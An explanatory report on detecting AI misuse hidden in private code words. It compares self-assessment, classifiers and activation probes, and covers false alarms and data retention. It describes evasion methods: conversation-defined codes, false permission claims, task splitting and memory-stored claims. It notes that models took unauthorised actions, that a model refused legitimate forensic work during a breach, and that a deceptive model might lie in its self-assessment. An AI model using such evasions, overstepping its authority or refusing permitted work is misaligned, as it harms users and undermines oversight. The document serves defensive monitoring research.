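More encouragingly, recall at the same 1% false-positive rate rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, according to 凤凰网. Larger models also understood hidden meanings better in the Doublespeak experiments. When an assistant assesses its own conversations, upgrading it also improves detection. A company that uses a separate small classifier might upgrade only the assistant, and the classifier could then miss codes that the new assistant understands.

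The researchers also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and tested whether Claude could still flag them. Recall barely fell, and for fraud it still ranged from 80% to over 90%, so Claude doesn't need training examples of every kind of harm. But conversations about fraud usually contain fraud-related words, while Leo's last question contains no words associated with secrets. A comparable test for private vocabulary would remove all examples of codes from the training data and keep the topics the same.

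### Reporting misuse after the reply

Self-assessment happens after the reply, so by the time Claude reports the leak, Leo may already know when the party starts. A company could hold back each reply until the assessment is finished. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic's researchers tested this, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the attacks that had worked before still succeeded. Attackers can also see which wording gets blocked and keep rephrasing until something gets through.

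Anthropic therefore uses the assessments mainly for monitoring. Every night, its system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. Attackers get no immediate sign that Claude has flagged them. This approach works much better against repeated misuse than against a single leaked secret. If Leo tried to learn the times of dozens of surprise parties, the pattern could stand out even if Claude missed several attempts.

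Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 gives examples. Self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by one customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026 it led investigators to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to automate scams in which fraudsters gain victims' trust online before taking their money. It also recorded cases in which Claude took actions that users had not authorised.

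These discoveries show that the method adds something to Anthropic's other safeguards, but not how much misuse it still misses. None of the reported cases depended on private vocabulary.

Administrators can also add permissions to the assessment instruction. For example, they can state that a security team may look for weaknesses in a particular piece of software, and Claude will still flag attacks on anything else. In the family's case, they could add that Nora's sister is organising the party. Claude could then ignore her questions about the greenhouse but still flag Leo's.

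### Earlier versions of the idea

In early experiments, a model judged a reply without seeing the conversation. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, then asked a language model whether each reply was harmful. The judge could be a fresh copy of the model that had written the reply.

GPT-3.5 judged its own replies with 99% accuracy when the question came after the text. The order mattered more for Llama 2, which wrongly flagged 42% of its own harmless replies, including one about opening a spreadsheet, when the question came first, but only 9% when it came last. Its recall also rose slightly, from 96% to 98%. Self-assessment also puts the question last, the only order that lets the model reuse its stored computation.

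This early method would be no use against Leo's code, however accurate the judge, because the judge never receives his definition.

*Self-Guard*, by Wang and colleagues (2023), trained a model to judge its own replies. The model first learned to recognise harmful content, then to end each reply with a tag marking it as harmful or harmless. A simple filter could use the tag to determine whether the reply was shown to the user. The model has access to the user's messages as well as its own reply when it writes the tag, so in principle it could take Leo's definition into account.

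Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI worked on the related problem of getting a model to admit its own misconduct. They trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the answer's reward, so the model had less reason to hide a bad answer. When the model had lied or left out a failing in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession.

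A confession mainly covers what the model did, while Anthropic's self-assessment mainly covers what the user wanted. In the greenhouse case, the assistant would confess that it had broken its promise to the family, and would report in a self-assessment that Leo had used a code to get the time. An assistant might do only one of these. For example, it might admit that it revealed the time but not notice that the code was meant to get around the rule.

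### When a model answers what it judges harmful

Asking a model to assess its own conversation is most useful if it can recognise harm in a request it has just answered. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, by researchers at the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, reports many signs that models can do this. In January and February 2025, the researchers compared specialised safety products with general language models, which they simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Their benchmark, BELLS, had 990 plain prompts, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful ones, and more than 5,000 disguised versions.

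The general models did better overall. Two of the specialised products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plain harmful requests in some of the most dangerous categories. Some products had apparently learned to recognise common disguises instead of harmful content, since they flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in one of those disguises. A product like that would have little to detect in Leo's last question, which is in ordinary English.

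Combining the votes of three general models raised the detection rate to 94%, from 90% for the best single model. The researchers tested this on only 100 prompts, some of them harmless, so the improvement amounts to a few prompts at most.

Despite the BELLS results, a small specialised classifier can outperform a general model if its developers train it to reason about what it reads. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with eight billion weights to reason before judging a text. Across 13 benchmarks, its average F1 was 5.74 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4o, which also reasoned step by step, and 20.84 points higher than Llama Guard 3's. Neither study tested whether a judge could use earlier messages to work out a private meaning.

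The BELLS researchers also compared how each model responded to a prompt with how it classified the same prompt when asked. The two were inconsistent for about 30% of prompts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for more than 50% with Mistral Large and Grok-2. These figures include harmless prompts that a model refused as well as harmful ones that it answered, so the share of harmful requests answered may be lower. These models are also several generations old.

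Even so, a model's answer may not show whether it represents the request as harmful, which fits the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Asking the model to assess the conversation gives it a separate chance to flag any harm it has detected.

Readers of the BELLS results objected that having a model monitor itself would roughly double the computation. That is true if a second copy reprocesses the whole conversation, but reusing the KV cache removes most of the extra work.

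### Whether the same context misleads the model twice

A model that understood a conversation's coded language is well placed to explain it, but whatever persuaded it to answer may also lead it to judge the answer acceptable. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. Small moderation models may be worse at understanding context, but they are separate from the model the user has already persuaded.

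How serious this is depends on why the assistant answered. If it took "greenhouse" literally, it will probably make the same mistake when it assesses the conversation, but its answer won't have revealed the time of the party. If it understood the code and answered without considering the family's instruction, a direct question about safety could make it notice the problem. The case is hardest when the assistant considered the instruction and decided that Leo was an exception, because the messages that led to that decision are still in the conversation it is assessing.

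An overall recall figure could hide this weakness, because the assessments also cover conversations in which Claude refused. To use invented numbers, suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, and Claude refused in 900 of them. If self-assessment catches 85% of those 900 but only 15% of the 100 in which Claude complied, it catches 765 + 15 = 780 conversations. Its recall is then 78%, although it misses most of the conversations in which harm was done. Researchers should therefore report recall separately for conversations in which the model complied.

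The main reply to the objection is that a new question changes the model's task from helping Leo to assessing the conversation. The model is then explicitly instructed to look for harm, and its training rewards it for finding harm where it exists. Similarly, GPT-3 explained dog whistles far more often when the prompt suggested that they had a hidden meaning.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a single input could mislead both the model that answered and the model that reviewed, but less often than attacks succeeded without a review. This evidence for Anthropic's method is indirect, because the reviewer was not always the model that answered, and it received a separate prompt instead of continuing the conversation.

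An outside classifier isn't fully independent either. If it reads the whole conversation, it also reads whatever Leo wrote to persuade the assistant. It may be harder to persuade because it has different training and hasn't already agreed to help him, but a claim that persuades one model may also persuade another.

Both sides of the dispute can use more than one safeguard. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional safeguard, and Anthropic uses classifiers for Fable 5 alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact. O’Shei also expects companies to combine self-assessment with outside checks.

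A model that deliberately deceives its developers in its answers could also lie in its assessment. Self-assessment is therefore weak evidence of the model's own honesty, though this matters less when the user is the one hiding something.

### A successful and a failed assessment

Suppose Leo also mentions that he is bringing the cake before he asks for the time. The assistant then tells him to come at seven and use the side gate. The table shows two assessments the assistant might write.

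| Part of the assessment | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful request | Yes | No |
| Kind of harm | Revealing confidential information | None |
| Priority | Low | None |
| Refused | No | No |
| Reason | The user called a surprise party "the greenhouse" and obtained its time, which the organisers had asked the assistant not to reveal. | The user is helping with a party that he calls "the greenhouse" and needed to know when to bring the cake. |

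A model can decode private vocabulary and still misjudge who may be told the information. The failed assessment explains the code correctly but treats anyone who brings a cake as allowed to know the time, although the family told the assistant not to reveal the details to anyone. The same mistake may have led the assistant to answer in the first place.

The failed assessment could still be useful, because a reviewer who read it would know what "the greenhouse" meant and could see that the time had leaked. But a reviewer would probably never see it, because it had no flag and no priority. A company could reduce this risk by having the model report any private vocabulary separately from its verdict on harm. A second classifier could then check those conversations, although many of them would contain only innocent nicknames.

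The assistant should also assess Priya's conversation about repotting tomatoes. If it flags her question too, it might be responding to the word "greenhouse" or to any request for a time.

Researchers could test the objection about shared failure with conversations in which an assistant has revealed a secret in private vocabulary. Three reviewers would judge each conversation: the assistant continuing it, a fresh copy of that assistant given the transcript as a document to review, and a different model of similar ability given the same document. Researchers could also use conversations like Priya's to measure how often each reviewer raises a false alarm.

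If the fresh copy caught leaks that the original assistant missed, the assistant probably missed them because it took part in the conversation. If only the different model caught them, the more likely cause would be the assistant's training. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for private vocabulary. Using a fresh copy would also take more computation, because a copy that receives the conversation as a document can't reuse the assistant's stored computation and has to process the whole transcript again.

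## Comparing detectors and counting false alarms

Exchange classifiers, internal monitors and self-assessment might each catch Leo's question about the greenhouse. No published study appears to have compared all three on meanings that form within one conversation. Each method has published results, but the percentages are less comparable than they look.

### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

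*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to detect when someone uses an AI agent for cyberattacks. Unlike a linear probe, it keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read only the text caught 72.7%. We can't conclude from these percentages that self-assessment, at 78%, ranks between the two methods.

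| Detector | Result | Harm | Reference label | Harmless material flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe by Alfano and colleagues | Caught 93.1% | Cyberattacks | A language model's verdict on each passage | At most 5% of sessions |
| Self-assessment by Claude Fable 5 | Caught 78% | Misuse in general | A stronger classifier's verdict on each conversation | 1% |
| Anthropic's all-layer probe | Let about 1.4% of attacks succeed | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One label for each exchange | 0.1% of WildChat |
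| Llama-Guard-3-8B on Doublespeak | Caught 8% | Harmful requests in private vocabulary | Every request was harmful by design | Not measured |

The unit of counting alone can change a detector's score. If every harmful conversation contains two harmful passages and a detector catches exactly one in each conversation, its recall is 50% by passage and 100% by conversation. The choice of harmless material matters as much. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes at their default threshold flagged between 29% and 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't. The same probes would probably have flagged far fewer harmless requests if those requests had been about recipes and holiday plans.

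*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closest to a shared test. Karne ran four text classifiers and three internal monitors on the same 647 harmful requests, setting each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Gemma-4-31B, the model being protected, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. The text classifiers caught between 4% and 55% of those 340, and the internal monitors caught between 21% and 24%.

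The best text classifier beat every internal monitor in Karne's test, but the probe beat the text monitor in the test by Alfano and colleagues. Even in comparisons on shared data, the ranking of the two approaches can change with the harms and the particular detectors.

Karne's requests were single messages, and a careful reader could infer their aim without any history, unlike that of Leo's last question. The test also left out self-assessment. Other studies come close in different ways. *AERIC* compares an internal monitor with text classifiers on harmful dialogue. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a text-based detector for harmful chats whose wording keeps changing. The detector predicts the topic, signs of harm, severity and type of harm, in that order, to help it interpret new expressions in context.

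### Four versions of every conversation

A fair test could use four versions of each conversation. In the example below, the assistant has instructions to keep Nora's party secret, while the same calendar openly lists a street picnic.

| Intended meaning | Coded version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Leo calls Nora's party "the greenhouse", then asks, "What time should people get to the greenhouse?" | "What time should people get to Nora's party?" |
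| Innocent | Leo calls the picnic "the greenhouse", then asks, "What time should people get to the greenhouse?" | "What time should people get to the picnic?" |

The coded versions end with the same message, so a detector can't separate them without using the earlier messages. Both also contain a code, so flagging every definition wouldn't separate them either. The plain versions help explain a detector's mistakes. If it misses the party in both wordings, its problem is with the secrecy rule. If it catches the party only in the plain version, its problem is with the code. If it flags the picnic only when Leo gives it a private name, it is reacting to private names.

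Researchers could then vary how the meaning forms (by stated definition, repeated use or gradual drift) and how much unrelated talk separates the turns that establish it from the last question. They could also vary whether the detector can see those turns or they are in a stored note that only the assistant receives. With three lengths of unrelated talk, say 50, 1,000 and 20,000 words, this makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conditions.

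The hidden note also provides a check on the test. A text classifier that isn't given the note should do no better than chance on the coded pair. If it does better, the conversations contain an accidental clue, such as parties always starting in the evening and picnics always starting at noon.

All the detectors should judge the same recorded conversations. *AERIC* did this by replaying identical answers to each classifier, so none benefited from an easier reply. For self-assessment, the assistant being tested would have to write the replies itself, or it would be judging another model's work. The researchers should also record when each detector first raises a flag, because a flag raised after the reply is too late to keep the secret.

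The researchers choose each intended meaning, so they don't need another classifier to supply the correct answers. But they must make sure that each label matches the detector's input. The two didn't match for the dialogue fragments that *GLiGuard* missed.

When detectors are compared, each should flag the same share of ordinary conversations, perhaps 0.1%. Setting each detector's threshold takes a large separate collection of harmless conversations. Among 100,000 conversations, 0.1% is 100 flags, give or take about 20 by chance, but among 1,000 it is a single flag. A self-assessment's yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust, but one could be set on its priority score.

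With thresholds fixed, the main results would be recall in each condition and the false-positive rate on the innocent coded versions. With 200 forbidden conversations per condition, a measured recall of 78% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Recall should also be reported separately for answered and refused requests. On the indirect wordings, Karne's monitors caught the refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as the answered ones.

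### How rare misuse affects the count

Even a detector with good results on such a test could produce mostly false alarms in use. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common harm is:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of all conversations that are harmful.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. A detector with 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 78 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 78 of its 10,077 flags are correct, so its precision is 0.8%. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours to find those 78 conversations.

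| Harmful conversations per million | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 78 | about 500 | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |

These inputs are illustrative. The numbers of harmful conversations are invented, the 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, and the 0.05% comes from a different system. The second row is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally lowers recall.

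A low overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate within a small group. Suppose that 5,000 of about a million harmless conversations contain innocent private vocabulary, and that a detector flags 20% of those but only 0.05% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.15%, or about 1,500 false alarms, and two-thirds of them are against people using innocent private vocabulary.

A service can reduce the damage from false alarms by waiting for several flags on one account, much as Anthropic does in the nightly grouping that 凤凰网 describes. If someone has 20 ordinary conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about one in a thousand.

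That protection fails for people whose ordinary vocabulary keeps triggering the detector. If a team's project is called Greenhouse and the detector flags 20% of conversations about it, 20 such conversations have a 79% chance of producing at least three flags. The rule would then single out the team because its false alarms share a cause, the project's name.

### When detectors miss the same conversations

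Two detectors that each miss 22% of harmful conversations jointly miss 0.22 × 0.22, or 4.8%, if their errors are independent, and 22% if their errors coincide. For cases in between,

joint miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each detector and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of about 13%.

Anthropic's probe and external classifier complemented each other well, but most pairs of detectors in Karne's test did not. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than independent errors would predict. Karne examined 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best single classifier missed 153 of these and the best pair missed 108.

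Most of that improvement came from flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones. The pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and when Karne loosened the best single classifier's threshold to match that rate, it let only 116 of the requests through. When Karne limited each pair to flagging 1% of harmless prompts in total, no pair beat the best single classifier by flagging every request that either detector flagged.

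Karne traced the shared misses to a tendency to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne left the text of indirect requests unchanged but shifted a classifier's activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt versions. The classifier then flagged every request that the model had answered, up from 26%. A shift calculated from harmless requests worked nearly as well, so the classifier was responding largely to bluntness.

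Leo's last question is not bluntly worded, so detectors that rely on wording would probably all miss it. A second detector is more likely to help if it has information the first lacks, such as a stored definition. Measuring ρ separately in each condition of the four-version test could show where a second detector is worth adding.

### How often attackers use codes

No reliable figure exists for how much misuse involves private vocabulary. The most direct evidence comes from *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Talos, Cisco's security research group. Talos studied prompt logs and other files that attackers' AI tools had left behind.

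They found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, attackers wrote some version of "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. Some claimed to own the computers they were targeting, and others described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a program that pays people for reporting flaws. One model objected that a bulk-email scheme was close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the user claimed the recipients were former customers.

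Other methods more closely resembled private vocabulary. The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus divided each operation among many agents and described the tasks with neutral verbs, and the researchers found little or no sign that the models objected. Another attacker stored a claim of permission in an assistant's memory, where it applied to every later session. A code's definition could be stored there too.

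Simply claiming to have permission is easier than inventing a code, so attackers have little reason to use codes while such claims work. If models become harder to persuade, codes may become more common. The Cisco Talos findings therefore describe how attackers behaved under the safeguards of the time and may not predict what they will do next.

The sample also has gaps that could hide codes. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers exposed the material online by accident, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. The logs came from tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and they provide little evidence about misuse in ordinary chat apps or about harms other than cybercrime. For one attacker, the researchers recovered instructions and finished software but no conversation. The analysts could also miss a good code, since they would have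 no reason to include a log that seems to be about tomatoes.

Cisco Talos doesn't give the total number of logs, so the findings can't be turned into a rate. Even if 100 independently sampled logs contained no codes, about 3% of all logs could still contain them, because at that rate a sample of 100 would have none about 5% of the time.

People invent codes on the spot to get around filters. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that when the gaming platform's filter blocked part of an insult, some players sent a shortened substitute whose meaning was clear from their earlier messages. Every such code word the researchers observed was an insult to another person, so the finding doesn't show how often people use codes to get harmful help from an AI.

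### Who triggers false alarms

Many innocent people use private vocabulary with an assistant. People playing a game might call a rival base "the greenhouse" and ask when to raid it, which sounds more harmful than it is. A novelist might want smuggler characters to speak in code, and a company might give an unannounced product a codename. Someone planning to leave an abusive partner might use an agreed word for a shelter, and someone who is ill might avoid naming the illness on a shared computer.

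The last two cases are especially hard for a detector. Leo explains that his aunt may be looking over his shoulder, and a person hiding from an abusive partner may give almost the same reason for using a code. A person's purpose is better evidence than the secrecy, but that purpose may not appear in the transcript.

No published study appears to have measured false alarms for any of these groups, but related research shows that systems that rely on vocabulary can refuse innocent people. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems. Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. The assistants themselves refused these prompts, so a separate classifier might behave differently.

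Such refusals can have serious consequences. According to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, in July 2026 a cloud-based model refused to analyse forensic data during a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the refusal delayed the company's response.

An exemption for innocent uses can make a detector miss more harm. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how models moderate reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. When the researchers changed the policy to protect reclaimed uses, the models also became less likely to flag abuse. An instruction to ignore nicknames could similarly make a detector less likely to flag Leo's request.

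Training on both harmful and harmless examples seems more promising. Karne trained a classifier on harmful requests in all three wordings, and its recall on answered indirect requests rose from 24% to 98%. But it also began to flag 16% of harmless indirect requests, because all the indirect examples in its training had been harmful. After Karne added harmless requests in the same three wordings, that rate fell to 1.1%, and recall was still 89%.

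Some of the four-version conversations could be used as this kind of training data for private vocabulary, and the rest kept for testing. Karne's results also suggest checking for side effects. Even the detector trained with harmless indirect requests flagged 9% of innocent questions containing a violent-sounding word, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4% before training.

### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

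A company could screen a whole conversation without keeping it, by checking each exchange as it happens and deleting the conversation when it ends. It has more reason to keep conversations if it wants to compare several of them, or if a person needs to check a flag later.

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic argues that such comparisons are necessary for its most capable models. The most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5. This mainly affected organisations that previously had zero-retention arrangements, since Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans.

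Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found the new rule hard to accept. Banks and law firms, for example, may hold information that an outside reviewer has no right to see. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and send the customer an alert that contains no prompts or replies. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

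OpenAI has tested a similar system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying conversation.

These systems reduce the number of outsiders who can read a conversation, but they still depend on storing it. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a company that stores them all stores 999,900 harmless ones. False alarms add to the intrusion, because a person may have to read an innocent conversation to clear it.

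Reviewers also can't tell what a code word means from an alert that contains no prompts or replies. Someone who received an alert about Leo would have to open the stored conversation to learn what "the greenhouse" meant. The customer's staff may be good at this, since they would recognise Greenhouse as their product's name and an outside reviewer might not.

Sending alerts to the customer could expose an employee who had used a private word for an illness on a work account, because a colleague would review the false alarm. It also offers less protection when the customer is the one misusing the model.
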